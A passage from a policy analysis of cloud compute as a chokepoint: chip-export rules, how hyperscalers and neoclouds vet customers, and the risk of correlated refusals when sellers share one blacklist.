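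Chinese customers have rented advanced chips when the law gave sellers no reason to refuse. Reuters reported in August 2024 that Shenzhen University had paid about $28,000, through an intermediary, for an AWS account with access to A100 and H100 chips, which US companies weren't allowed to ship to China. In November 2025, the Wall Street Journal reported that INF Tech, a Shanghai startup, was getting access to about 2,300 of Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data center. Neither arrangement appears to have been illegal at the time.

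INF Tech's chips would be about seven times over the new US limit. The November rule could therefore stop a deal like that one, but not a purchase as small as Shenzhen University's. Existing data centers have until February to comply, so it is too early to say how well the rule works.

### Hyperscalers and neoclouds

There is little public evidence on whether hyperscalers check customers more carefully than neoclouds do. Heim and colleagues looked at AWS, Google and Microsoft alongside three smaller sellers, CoreWeave, Fluidstack and Lambda, and found that sellers of both sizes typically collect names, payment details and internet addresses. But collecting a name doesn't prove that it's real, and nobody seems to have published figures on how many suspicious customers each company turns away.

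Hyperscalers have some advantages as gatekeepers. They have government contracts to protect and large compliance departments. New customers usually have to request a higher limit before they can rent many top-end chips at once, which gives the company a chance to ask questions. But a hyperscaler has an enormous number of customers and many resellers, so it may not know who is using a machine. Shenzhen University, for example, got its AWS account through a reseller.

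Neoclouds vary widely. CoreWeave sells mostly large, long-term contracts, and Microsoft alone provided 62 percent of its revenue in 2024. A company with so few major customers can easily find out who they are, though it may know less about who those customers serve. At the other end of the market, Vast.ai rents out other people's machines by the hour and accepts cryptocurrency. Scattered machines like these are nearly useless for training a frontier model but good enough to run an open-weight model without filters. A customer who wants to do that can choose from dozens of other sellers.

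A cloud company's debt may affect its willingness to refuse customers more than its size does. A neocloud that borrowed heavily to buy its chips can't leave them idle for long, so it has more to lose than Amazon does by turning away a large customer. If demand for computing fell, new, indebted sellers would be the most likely to accept customers that other clouds had refused.

A regulator could send test customers with suspicious stories to 20 sellers, as financial researchers have done to see who will set up an anonymous shell company. It would learn how often sellers refuse and whether they refuse the same people. The example above suggests that whether the refusals overlap is as important as how often they happen.

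### The risk of gatekeepers with too much power

The measures that make refusals effective also make mistakes more harmful. Suppose each of five sellers wrongly rejects 2 percent of innocent customers. If they decide independently, all five reject only about three innocent customers in a billion. If all five follow one list with the same error rate, 2 percent of innocent customers can't rent from any of them.

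Something similar happened to Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner partly owned by Russia's Rosneft. In July 2025, after the EU sanctioned it, Microsoft cut off Nayara's email and other services, although the company is in India and said it had paid for them in full. Nayara sued in Delhi and moved its email to an Indian provider, and Microsoft restored the service within days. Being able to switch sellers protected Nayara from what it considered an unjust decision, but it also helps customers that every seller should refuse.

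A host could also refuse to serve a competitor to hold it back and call that a safety decision, or it could be too lenient. Heim and colleagues warn that a cloud company closely tied to a lab has an unusually strong incentive to join it in false reporting. They suggest outside inspections, whistleblower protection, and an appeals process for customers.

Regulation itself may concentrate the market. Large companies can spread the cost of identity checks over far more customers, and the November rule gives US companies a more direct advantage. It requires licenses for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, but generally exempts shipments to companies with US headquarters as long as the supplier reports them, so Microsoft can expand in Malaysia more easily than a Malaysian neocloud can. With fewer sellers, a dangerous customer would have more trouble finding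 one that will accept it, but a customer who is wrongly refused would also have fewer alternatives.

A high threshold limits most of these dangers. Only a few dozen organizations in the world rent enough computing power to train a frontier model, and a government could give each of them a careful review, written reasons and a right to appeal. It couldn't do the same for the millions of people who use hosted models, so a shared blacklist for them would have to rely on automated decisions, and anyone wrongly rejected would often have no way to learn why.
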